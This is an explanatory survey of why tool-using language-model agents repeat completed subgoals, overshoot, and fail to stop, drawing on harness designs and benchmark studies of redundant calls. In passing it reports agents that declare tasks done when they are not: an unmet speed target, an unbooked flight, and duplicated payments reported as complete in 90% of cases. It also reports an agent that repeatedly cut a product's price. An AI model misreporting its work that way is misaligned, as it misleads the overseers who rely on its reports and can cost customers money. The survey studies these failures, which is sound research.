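# Why language-model agents repeat completed subgoals and miss the point at which to stop

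## How a tool-using agent works through a long task

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. These agents fix bugs, search the web and change customers' records, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. They often repeat work, such as searching again for a fact they have found or redoing a finished step. They may also carry on after the task is complete, sometimes undoing their own result. Explaining these failures requires knowing what information the model has when it chooses an action and what determines when the run ends.

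### The loop

The harness is the software around the model. It runs the model's tool calls (requests to run a function, such as a search or a database update), supplies the text the model reads, and can end the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

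Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes a request to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The model then writes a short text reply, and the run ends. The sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results is called the trajectory. This one contains the same test command twice, which is appropriate because the edit had changed what the command would return.

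Having the model write out thoughts between its actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method. In its notation, the agent at step t has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains the observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) picks the next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action drawn from L. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation; it only adds a sentence or two to the context. When the agent notes that it has found the pepper shaker, the note helps only as text that later steps can use.

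ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. The ReAct prompts for it included example thoughts that split up the goal, noted completed subgoals and picked the next one. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. Yao and colleagues saw agents without thoughts lose track of the state of the household. They also tried limiting thoughts to the state of the environment and what remained to be done. That version reached 53%, and its agents often misjudged when a subgoal was finished.

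Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts contribute to this. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld performance to the close similarity between the example problems in the prompt and the task, and finds no benefit from interleaving reasoning with action as such. The format spread anyway, and so did the problem of repetition. Yao and colleagues had already noted that on a question-answering benchmark, the model often repeated its previous thoughts and actions. They classed this as a reasoning error, a wider category that made up 47% of the ReAct failures they labelled by hand. They suspected that the cause was the decoding method, which always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

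### What the model has to go on

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read and write in one call. Each request Codex makes to the model is self-contained, so the harness resends the whole history every time, and Bolin concedes that the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. The context is therefore the model's only working record of the run, unless the harness keeps another. If the context doesn't show that a step is finished, the model can recover that fact only by checking again.

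Long runs exceed the context window. The harness then compacts the history, replacing it with something shorter. Codex substitutes a reduced list of items, including an encrypted one intended to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Anthropic's kit summarises the older part and keeps the most recent exchanges, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive. Search results can presumably be lost too. If so, repeating a search after compaction may be the only sensible thing to do, since the agent can no longer read the answer.

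Some harnesses therefore keep a second record. In one experiment at Anthropic, an initial agent broke a product specification into a task list, and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving written material to carry context into the next session. Codex gives its model a tool for updating a plan. Such a list survives compaction, but if the model ticks off the items itself, the list is no more accurate than the model's judgment at the time.

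Harnesses also include fixes for the tendencies of particular models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. The article cautions that such fixes depend on assumptions that become outdated as models improve. Any measurement of how often an agent repeats itself is therefore specific to the model and harness tested.

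### How a task splits into subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate condition that an agent must meet to reach a task's final goal. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) uses the example of a request to find the location and opening hours of the GameStop shop closest to a given zip code and to set it as the home store. Some of the subgoals are explicit in the request. Others are implicit, such as reaching the store finder and entering the zip code.

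Their framework represents a plan as a list of subgoals P = [g₁, …, gₙ] and gives each subgoal a postcondition check Φ. After the agent acts, Φ(gᵢ, s′) = 1 exactly when the effects of gᵢ hold in the resulting state s′. If they hold, the agent moves to the next subgoal; otherwise it retries, and after repeated failure it replans. Moving on should depend on whether these effects hold, but in practice a language model judges this by reading the recent actions and the page they led to, so the value of Φ that the agent receives can be wrong.

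The same task can be divided into subgoals in different ways. On 104 tasks on live websites, plans that Aghzal and colleagues derived from expert annotations averaged 3.04 subgoals and 7.08 low-level actions such as clicks. When OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano planned in ordinary language, it averaged 5.51 subgoals and 11.94 actions, and 29.4% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. Making the model plan in a formal language with explicit preconditions and effects reduced the averages to 4.39 subgoals and 8.89 actions. Plans in ordinary language could also leave out implicit requirements. An agent can therefore waste considerable effort on unnecessary steps without repeating a single call, or complete every item in its plan and leave the task unfinished because the plan omitted a requirement.

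### Who can end a run

The model usually ends the loop. In Codex and in Anthropic's kit, the loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool. Other harnesses give the model a dedicated tool for stopping, as ReAct did with its "finish" action, or scan its text for an agreed phrase. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses. In 13 of them, whether the loop continues depends on a signal from the model. In three it depends on the framework's own code, and the documentation for the last was unclear. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than sampling them, so 13 in 17 doesn't estimate market share, but the pattern is clearly common. The model also decides when to stop in GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose documentation, *The agent loop*, calls the harness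 "purely mechanical".

When a reply without a tool call ends the run, any turn in which the model only writes text counts as a decision to stop. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, gives a text-only reply the status "finished", although Wang and colleagues point out that its code also defines a status for being stuck. GitHub uses two signals, one that always fires when the loop ends and another that fires only if the model explicitly marks the task complete. In Copilot's autonomous mode, if the loop ends without that mark, the harness adds a message that the model is not done until the task is fully complete, and the loop starts again. This protects against quitting early, but an agent that had finished and only failed to say so is also told to keep working.

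The harness can also end the run by rule, most simply by capping steps or spending. Yao and colleagues allowed ReAct seven steps on one benchmark and five on another, after finding that more steps did not help. Anthropic notes that without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. But a cap applies regardless of what the agent has achieved. In the example of the failing tests, a limit of two turns would have halted the run just before the edit that fixed them. More elaborate rules use structured data about the task to determine when to stop, but someone has to write these rules for each task.

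The remaining possibility is an outside check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /goal command that lets the user set a completion condition. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent receives the reason and starts another turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the transcript shows. Conditions therefore work best when the agent's output can demonstrate that they have been met, as with a passing test suite. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends adding an explicit turn limit. For conditions that a program can test, Claude Code can run a script at the end of each turn, so that the decision doesn't depend on the second model's judgment.

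A harness that relies on the model's own signal can stop a run before the task is complete. In a simulated telecom support task that Wang and colleagues recorded, the customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. It measured only 27.5, but the model called its "done" tool and the harness stopped the run. They also found that almost every model they tested reports progress reliably at some stages of a task and unreliably at others.

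### Four links between a finished subgoal and the next step

For an agent to leave a subgoal behind at the right moment, four things must all be true.

1. The condition holds in the world.
2. The agent has seen evidence that it holds.
3. The agent judges the condition met.
4. The agent acts on that judgment, by turning to the next subgoal or ending the run.

"Judges" here means that the model, given its context, treats the subgoal as finished, whether or not it writes that down. This need not involve anything like human deliberation.

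An agent can complete a task without recognising that it has done so. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated house that turns on a lamp as instructed, fails to recognise that the task is complete, and keeps navigating. Most benchmarks would score this the same as never having reached the lamp. The paper instead scores the final state of the house separately from whether the agent closes the episode with a correct report. Two of the models tested brought the house into the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but one also closed with a correct report in 37.1% of episodes and the other in only 17.4%. The setting is hard because the agents see only camera images and get no confirmation that an action worked. An agent whose database replies "record updated" has better evidence. An agent can also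 report that a task is complete when it isn't. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when it hasn't. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents counts as the outcome only whether the reservation exists in the database.

Suppose an agent has to change a customer's delivery address and sends the same update twice. The first update may have failed, which makes the second necessary. It may have succeeded, but the tool returned an empty reply or compaction later removed the reply from the context. The confirmation may still be in the context, but the model treats the address as unchanged. Or the model may have written that the address is now correct and then sent the update anyway. The two calls are identical in all of these cases, but the remedies have little in common. For example, a more reliable tool would not help a model that repeats the update after correctly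 concluding that the address has changed.

This is why the trajectory alone rarely shows the cause. The agent's written thoughts help somewhat. If the agent writes that a subgoal is complete just before repeating a call, that strongly suggests its judgment was correct but its action did not follow from it. However, many trajectories contain no such statement, and a thought is also model output, which may not reflect what drove the next action. To separate the explanations, a researcher usually needs the true state of the environment, or an experiment that changes one condition and holds the rest fixed. Chen and colleagues have the true state but still decline to infer an internal cause from each failure.

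Reflexion, a method for letting agents learn from failed attempts, used an early safeguard that didn't diagnose why an agent was stuck (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). On ALFWorld, a hand-written rule interrupted the agent when it had executed the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions in all. The agent then wrote a reflection on its mistake, stored it in memory, and began again in a reset household. Reflexion agents completed 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated trials. The comparison agents had the same rule and resets but wrote no reflections, and they stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, so the extra gain came from the reflections and not from the interruptions.

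A common error in the failed runs was that the agent kept acting as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. A repetition rule can catch this if the agent keeps trying the same action and getting the same result. If the agent rewords its search each time, the rule would miss the error, at least until the limit of 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues then restarted the agent in a fresh copy of the simulated house, but an agent that has already changed a real customer's order can't start over this way.

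## What counts as a completed subgoal and as a redundant call

Whether an agent's call is wasted depends on what the task still needs when the agent makes it. Searching the trajectory for identical calls is therefore not a reliable way to count wasted ones. In the example of the failing tests, the agent was right to run the same command twice. Counting wasted calls first requires a definition of when part of a task is done.

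### A subgoal as a condition on the current state

Automated planning, the field that studies how to compute sequences of actions, has a definition that works here. In the version that Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, use, a state assigns a value to every variable that describes the world, such as "order status: delivered" or "hall lamp: on". A goal G assigns values to only some of these variables. A state s satisfies the goal when G ⊆ s, meaning that s has every value G asks for. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects. After an action a, each variable v has the value

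s′[v] = eff(a)[v] if the effects of a include v, and s′[v] = s[v] otherwise.

In other words, an action overwrites the variables it affects and leaves the rest alone.

A subgoal is a smaller condition of the same kind, and it is satisfied when that condition holds in the current state, regardless of what the agent has done or believes. If a customer asks an agent to turn off paper bills and they are already off, the subgoal is satisfied before the agent does anything. A later action can undo a satisfied subgoal by overwriting the variable it depends on.

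Looking something up changes nothing in the outside world, so for information tasks the relevant state is the set of facts the agent holds. This set grows by a simple rule, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, apply in a record hidden from the agent:

Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ ∪ Oₜ

A redundant call is a tool call that adds no information the task still needs. Suppose an agent knows a shop's name and needs its address and opening hours, and its first search returns both. A second search that returns the address again is redundant because the agent already has it. A third that returns the owner's name is also redundant because, although the name is new, the task doesn't need it.

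The update rule assumes that the agent never loses a fact and that facts never go out of date. But compaction can remove the address from the context, and a stock level fetched before a purchase may be wrong afterwards. So a fact can count as "held" only if the agent can still read it and it is still true.

A call can also be redundant when it is worded differently from earlier ones. *TraceLite* (2026) analyzes runs by GPT-5.6-Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In these runs, 41.75% of tool results overlapped in text with at least one other result from the same run. In one case, two different operations returned the same Git diff, a listing of changes to the code, which a rule that looks for identical calls would miss. Text overlap is only a rough guide to redundancy, though, because a result can share most of its lines with an earlier one and still contain a new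 line that matters.

### What repetition does to different kinds of subgoal

Repetition does the least harm when the subgoal is to learn a fact. Once the agent has the shop's address, another search wastes time and money and fills up the context, but it usually won't make the agent lose the address.

The harm from carrying on too long depends partly on the tool's design. An agent that has to turn on a hall lamp can send "switch on" any number of times, but a second "toggle" turns the lamp off again. Engineers call an operation idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built simulated online services with both idempotent and non-idempotent operations. An "upsert", which adds a database row or overwrites the existing one, is idempotent, but sending an email is not, because each successful call sends another one.

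When a subgoal is a relative change, such as "reduce the price by 10%", the agent can't tell from the current state alone whether the subgoal is satisfied. A price of 90 dollars is right only if the product originally cost 100 dollars. The agent also needs a record of the original price or of having already made the change.

Some subgoals set a target number, such as "find 20 distinct items". *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these as complete when the number of distinct valid items reaches the target. An agent that has submitted 20 items including one duplicate has only 19 distinct items, so it must track which items it has found as well as how many it has submitted.

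Finally, a request such as "research this topic" has no clear end, because another source will nearly always add something. Someone has to define when further searches become redundant. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents to make fewer calls, does this for search tasks. A model reduces a known successful run to its essential steps and lists the evidence those steps found. The fraction of the list that a new run covers then measures how much of the evidence it has gathered. But these tasks had answers that could be graded automatically. For an open-ended research request, such a list would mostly reflect somebody's opinion of how much evidence is enough.

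### The price that an agent kept cutting

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, describe an agent that failed at a task asking for a relative change. The task, from a benchmark of simulated websites called WebArena, was "Reduce the price of this product by 10%". The agent started on the product's page in a shop's administration site. A single model both wrote the plan and chose the actions, producing a new plan at every step. It calculated the reduction correctly and entered the new price. It then only had to save, but it reduced the price again and kept reducing it until step 30. Something similar happened on a task that asked for a price increase.

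If the product cost 100 dollars and each cut took 10% off the current price, the first cut would give the correct price of 90 dollars. The next four would give 81, 72.90, 65.61 and 59.05 dollars. After n cuts the price would be 100 × 0.9ⁿ dollars, or about 12 dollars after 20 cuts.

The agent had two separate subgoals: to make the form show 90 dollars and to store 90 dollars in the shop's database. The first cut completed the form subgoal, and the second cut undid it. The agent never completed the database subgoal because it didn't save. If it had saved after the fifth cut, the shop would have sold the product for 59.05 dollars.

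This is overshoot: continuing to act on a subgoal after it is satisfied, sometimes undoing it. Overshoot and redundancy overlap, but neither includes the other. A second search for a known address is both. Looking up the shop's owner is redundant but not overshoot, since no subgoal concerned the owner. The second price cut is overshoot and worse than redundant, because the agent then had to put the price back to 90 dollars before saving.

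Zambrano and colleagues suggest that an agent that plans and acts at once can lose track of which step it has reached. The wording of the task may also have contributed. If an agent recalculates its target from the price currently on the screen, it will stop only when the price equals 90% of itself. No positive price meets that condition, so the agent would never reach a point at which to stop. Writing the target down as "set the price to 90 dollars" would replace the relative change with a fixed value, which the agent could set repeatedly without harm. This explanation is a guess that the trajectory neither confirms nor rules out.

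The same kind of agent also made the opposite mistake. Asked how long it takes to walk between two universities, it entered the origin and destination, and the next step in its plan was to click "Go". The agent assumed it had already clicked and waited for results until its turns ran out. Telling it to trust its record of finished steps might have helped with the price, but it would not have helped with the map and could have made that error more common.

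### Deleting a step to see whether it mattered

The definition of a redundant call doesn't provide a way to find one in a real trajectory. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, propose a test: remove a step and ask whether the run still succeeds. Let Z(τ) = 1 if trajectory τ completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let τ₋ₜ be the same trajectory without the agent's step t. Step t is redundant exactly when

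Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ₋ₜ) = 1.

They sort redundant steps into four types:

- An abnormal step is a tool call that fails for an accidental reason, such as a network error.
- A duplicated step has the same tool, the same arguments and the same output as an earlier one.
- An incorrect step calls a tool that is irrelevant to the task or that cannot yet run properly, for example because the agent doesn't have the customer's ID.
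- An exploratory step is part of the search for a solution but doesn't contribute directly to it. If a customer wants to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent looks up both FA-1002 and FA-1003, the lookup of FA-1002 is exploratory.

To see how the test works, suppose a customer wants a refund for a lamp but can't remember the order number. The shop's refund tool pays out every time an agent calls it.

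| Call | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer by email address | Customer ID and two order numbers, A and B |
| 2 | Look up order A | A kettle |
| 3 | Look up order B | The lamp, 40 dollars, delivered |
| 4 | Look up order B | Same as call 3 |
| 5 | Refund 40 dollars on order B | "Refund issued" |
| 6 | Look up order B | 40 dollars refunded |
| 7 | Refund 40 dollars on order B | "Refund issued" |

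If we leave out call 7 for now, the run is a success. Call 5 is necessary. Calls 2, 4 and 6 are redundant by the test, because the customer would have received the money without them.

Calls 1 and 3 are harder to classify. The formula keeps every other step unchanged, and call 5 already contains the order number and the amount, so the refund still goes through if a researcher replays the run without call 3. Literal replay would therefore mark every lookup in the table as redundant. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent could have known what to refund without the lookup, but that takes judgment. Hu and colleagues' annotation guidelines rely on such judgment when they class a lookup of the customer's information as necessary if the customer wants to cancel a flight.

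*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a training method that cuts wasted steps out of past runs, did test deletions by replay and met the same difficulty. It applies the test only to steps that change the environment, and labels every step that merely gathers information as necessary. This matters little in the two environments the paper mainly used, a simulated household and a simulated shop, where most steps change something. But in the refund example, five of the first six calls are lookups, so the method would find no redundancy, not even in call 4.

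### Duplicates and detours

Removing steps one at a time can also overcount redundant calls. Either call 3 or call 4 can be removed if the other remains, so the formula marks both as redundant. But an agent that made neither call would not know which order contained the lamp. Hu and colleagues' description of a duplicated step requires a match with an earlier call, so their annotators would flag only call 4.

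Planning researchers deal with this by testing sets of actions together. Del Toro and colleagues call a plan "perfectly justified" if no shorter subsequence of it is also a valid plan. By this standard, a plan passes with one of the two lookups but fails with both. Checking every subsequence is difficult because a run of 60 steps has more than 10¹⁸ of them. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) notes that deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

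Wen and colleagues use a procedure that takes less computation. They test the steps of a run in order and leave any step that can be removed out of all later tests. If two actions are interchangeable, they delete the earlier one and then have to keep the later one.

Wen and colleagues' procedure also corrects the opposite error. In one of their examples, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, goes back to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Both the trip to the bathroom and the return are wasted. But deleting only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, unable to take the clothes, so a test of single steps would count the return as necessary. The procedure deletes the trip to the bathroom before it tests the return, so it can delete the return as well.

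### Exploration and checking

The lookup of the kettle order is wasted only in hindsight, because the agent had no reason beforehand to prefer one order to the other. If the lamp is equally likely to be in any of k orders and the agent opens them one at a time, it will open (k − 1)/2 wrong ones on average, or two for a customer with five orders. An agent with the same information and tools can't do better except by luck. Call 2 also isn't redundant in the sense of adding nothing the task still needed, because it ruled out order A.

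*ET-Agent* (2026) includes a definition that comes closer to this view. One of its prompts asks a model to flag a tool call as redundant if the agent already had the information it needed, or if the call closely repeats an earlier one and seeks nothing new. Under this definition, call 4 is redundant but call 2 is not. This standard is better for judging an agent's decisions because it uses only what the agent could have known. The deletion test is better for estimating how much shorter a run could have been.

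Verification raises a similar problem. The refund tool had already returned "Refund issued", so call 6 added little information. If the tool had timed out instead, call 6 would have been the only way to find out whether to retry. Li tested this situation by letting a write (an action that changes stored data or has some other outside effect) succeed while hiding the confirmation from the agent. Six frontier models, instructed to perform every action exactly once, duplicated the write in only 0.5% of these episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18%. Training that penalised every check as waste could remove this habit and lead to double payments.

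How much redundancy a study finds depends heavily on its criterion. Ye and colleagues examined 221 trajectories from two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require search and other tools. They judged that 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer, and 82.8% of trajectories contained at least one such call. These removable calls include ones the agent could have merged with a neighbouring call, as when it splits a single request into several, and checks on results it had already confirmed. The 68.0% therefore reflects how far these runs were from an ideally short one more than how many bad decisions the agent made.

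Ye and colleagues also found that the most common waste, calls that returned no new relevant information, did the least harm. Repeats of an earlier call were less common but more strongly associated with wrong answers, and some of these loops continued until the agent reached its call limit. Wrong answers were also associated with what they call evidence gaps, in which a useful clue appears but the agent doesn't follow it up. A deletion test can't reveal an evidence gap because the agent never made the missing call.

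### The second refund

With call 7 restored, the customer receives 80 dollars instead of 40, and the result of the deletion test depends on how the researcher checks for success.

A strict check is common. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, requires the final database to be identical to the expected one. An agent can make any number of extra lookups and still pass, but one extra change to the database fails the run. By this standard the seven-call run fails, so Z(τ) = 0 and the formula classes none of the calls as redundant, including the second refund.

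A laxer check might test only whether the customer got a refund for the lamp. The run then succeeds, and call 7 counts as redundant, like a second lookup of the same order. Call 5 also counts as redundant, since call 7 would have refunded the customer anyway. With either check, the deletion test doesn't show that the shop lost 40 dollars.

Li's method does detect the second refund, because it counts effects. For each effect that the task requires, it compares how many times the effect occurred during the whole run with the number required. The task here required one refund and two occurred, so the second counts as a duplicate even if the agent later recovers the money; in Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged". For payments, emails and other actions with lasting consequences, the subgoal should therefore be "exactly one refund issued", not just "order refunded". This is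 still a condition on the current state if the state includes a record of past payments.

Agents rarely noticed these duplicates, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one. Some of these reports are excusable, because Li's experiment included cases in which the network delivered one request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message. Agents produced no duplicates in episodes without an injected fault. The results therefore concern how agents handle unreliable services and don't show a general tendency to pay people twice.

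Some duplicates aren't overshoot either, because the subgoal was still unsatisfied when the agent acted. In one of Li's conditions, a request times out but takes effect 90 seconds later. An agent that checks right away correctly finds no charge, so it sends another request, and the customer pays twice. The frontier models that almost never duplicated a write after a lost confirmation duplicated one in 56% of these episodes.

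Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Until a slow request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from one that has been lost. To finish the task when a request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again, so it will also resend a request that is slow enough and create a duplicate. It can avoid this only if it knows a limit on the delay or if the service can recognise a repeated request. Services recognise repeats with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a client retries. Making keys available for every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

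### How well models detect redundant steps

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, RedundancyBench, to test whether language models can identify redundant steps in other agents' runs. They ran the model Qwen-3.6-Plus on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks, and obtained 278 trajectories. They kept the 200 successful ones, which contain more than 8,000 steps. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or retail run succeeds only if the final database strictly matches the expected state. Any run in those two domains that left an extra refund in the database would therefore have been among the 78 that Hu and colleagues discarded.

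They then inserted artificial redundant steps, because the fixed tool sets limited the redundancy that occurred naturally. A program flagged repeated calls with identical results, calls outside a predefined list of correct actions, and messages that contained error keywords. Six human experts corrected these labels and reviewed one another's work. A single trajectory took about an hour. When in doubt, annotators had to label a step redundant, and a step with one necessary call and one redundant call counted as redundant. Because some steps were inserted and the labelling rules favour redundancy, the benchmark can test detectors but can't estimate how often agents make redundant calls.

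The test covered three models under three conditions. In the first, the model received the task and a single step. In the second, it also received the three steps before and the three after. In the third, it received the whole trajectory and labelled every step in one pass. The score is F1, averaged over trajectories. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are redundant) with recall (the share of redundant steps that are flagged), and a perfect detector would score 100%.

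| Model | Single step | Seven-step window | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.25% | 15.08% | 16.69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.20% | 24.88% | 22.88% |
| GPT-4o | 11.50% | 20.49% | 13.42% |

The best published score is 24.88%. Every model did worst on single steps, which is unsurprising, since a lookup on its own doesn't show whether the agent has made it before. Models did much better when they only had to decide whether a trajectory contained any redundant step. GPT-5.4 with the window was the most accurate, at 70.88%.

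Hu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of context works best and suggest that irrelevant material in long trajectories dilutes the model's attention. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.4 scored higher with the whole trajectory than with the window. The conditions also differ in more than context, since the model labels one step at a time in the window condition and every step at once in the whole-trajectory condition. GPT-4o's drop from 20.49% to 13.42% could come from having to produce so many labels at once.

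The published averages for GPT-5.4 also don't match the means of its scores in the three domains, although the other two models' averages do. GPT-5.4's means are 7.44% for single steps, 24.30% for the window and 28.79% for the whole trajectory, which would make GPT-5.4 with the whole trajectory the best detector. That result is still poor, and it varies widely by domain, from 8.03% on retail to 57.31% on telecom.

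The test itself may explain part of the models' low scores. F1 is undefined for a trajectory with no redundant steps, and if the scoring counted such trajectories as zero, the averages would understate what the models can do. The prompts told the models to mark suspicious steps as redundant, which encourages false alarms. GPT-5.4 also ran with its reasoning mode off.

Another experiment suggests that the labels are hard to reproduce. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the list of correct actions for the airline tasks, its score with the whole trajectory rose from 12.54% to 24.37%. The annotation had begun by flagging calls outside that same list, so one might have expected a far larger improvement. Either GPT-4o was bad at comparing a trajectory with a list, or the human corrections depended heavily on judgments that can't be made from the list alone, such as whether a lookup was a reasonable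 thing to try. The experts also had trouble with these judgments, even with written guidelines and the complete trajectory. An agent in the middle of a task has to decide whether a call is worth making before it has seen the result.

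## How often agents repeat work, lose direction or miss the point to stop

Published rates of wasted work range from almost 0% to more than 90%, depending on what the researchers count. Agents rarely repeat a near-identical search, for example, but their searches very often turn up nothing new. Some studies count calls, some count runs and some count only failed runs, so rates from different studies usually can't be compared.

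### Progress followed by drift

Liu and colleagues released PlanBench-XL in June 2026 to test agents that have far more tools than they can see at once. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. On each turn, the agent searches for tools that accept or return a certain kind of information, calls a tool it has already found, or gives its final answer. The calls form a chain. In a simplified example, the agent uses a user ID to find an order number, the order number to find a return request, and the return request to find the refund status. The benchmark's tasks need at least five different calls. The tools include 925 decoys, which are described as outdated or otherwise unreliable. A run ends when the agent answers or after 100 turns.

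Liu and colleagues call a tool call a progress call if it produces a new value that at least one valid route to the answer needs. A program worked out the valid routes in advance, so an agent gets credit for following any of them. Every other valid call is a non-progress call. They then sorted the failed runs of four models into four classes:

- No traction: the agent never makes a progress call.
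- Irrecoverable drift: the agent makes at least one progress call, then a non-progress call, and never progresses again.
- Weak recovery: the agent progresses again after a non-progress call but still fails.
- Format error: the agent fails because its requests don't fit the required format.

GPT-5.4 failed 48.1% of the tasks, and drift made up 72.4% of those failures, so it drifted and never progressed again in roughly a third of all its runs. Drift made up 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's failures. Weak recovery made up only 3.0% of failures pooled over the four models.

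Liu and colleagues take the 3.0% as evidence that agents rarely recover, but it leaves out agents that wasted a call, recovered and answered correctly. Those runs count as successes and appear in none of the four classes. The figure therefore shows that partial recovery is a rare way to fail, but not how likely an agent is to recover after a wasted call. The definitions of drift and weak recovery also overlap. A run in which the agent progressed, wasted a call, progressed again and then wasted all its remaining calls fits both. If such runs were classed as drift, the 3.0% understates even partial recovery.

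A non-progress call may look up a value the agent already has, but it may also try a decoy or return a new fact that no route needs. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in longer conversations, separates redundant calls from "justified attempts", which are well-motivated calls that produced an error or nothing useful. PlanBench-XL's drift class combines them, so the 72.4% measures how often failing agents lost direction, often after finding a suitable tool. It is only an upper limit on how often they fell into repeating finished steps.

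### Giving up and searching on

Once they had lost their way, the four models ended their runs very differently.

| Model | Accuracy | Average turns | Most common ending of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 22.92 | Gave up (77.3%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.19% | 57.87 | Searched to exhaustion (90.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 31.41 | Gave a wrong value (58.8%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.96% | 19.13 | Gave a wrong value (81.7%) |

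Although the prompt stated that every task was solvable, GPT-5.4 said it could not find the answer in 77.3% of its analysed failures, which exclude format errors. Gemini-3.5-Flash had almost the same accuracy, but its failed runs nearly always ended after repeated, unsuccessful searches for tools. A study that looked only for agents that run too long would detect Gemini-3.5-Flash's failures and miss GPT-5.4's, although both models usually failed by straying from a valid route.

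Taking more turns did not lead to more success. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 19.55 turns and solved 77.06% of the tasks, while Gemini-3.5-Flash used almost three times as many turns and solved 52.19%. Gemini-3.5-Flash searched for tools about ten times for every tool it called, compared with 1.6 times for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Some of the difference probably reflects general ability, since Gemini-3.5-Flash is a lighter model.

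Gemini-3.5-Flash's average of 57.87 turns may also misrepresent its typical run. If every exhausted search went to the limit of 100 turns, its other runs averaged about 26, not far above Gemini-3.1-Pro. On that assumption, the average is high mainly because the model searched at great length on the tasks it was failing.

### Wandering over known ground

An agent can fail to make progress because it has no task ready and must look for one, or because it knows of a ready task and doesn't do it. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using only the agent's moves. The agent walks around a grid one cell at a time and sees only which neighbouring cells are open. Some cells contain subgoals, which have prerequisites and are named with meaningless symbols so that general knowledge doesn't help. A subgoal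 is "pending" once its prerequisites are met and the agent has found its location.

At each step, the agent has a set of sensible targets:

- If nothing is pending, the targets are the reachable cells it hasn't visited, and it must explore.
- If the final goal is pending, that is the only target, and the agent must exploit what it knows.
- If other subgoals are pending and no unvisited cells remain, it must also exploit.
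- If other subgoals are pending and unvisited cells remain, it may do either.

A move that brings the agent no nearer to any target is an error. This rule alone would miss an agent pacing up and down a corridor with a target at each end, because every step takes it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which they compute over the moves since the agent last completed a subgoal or entered a new cell:

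Sₜ = cₜ + eₜ + nₜ

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e is the number of crossings of the same passage beyond the second, and n is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several targets, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. In the corridor, the third crossing of a passage is the first error. The first two crossings or visits carry no penalty, so an agent can walk into a dead end and back out.

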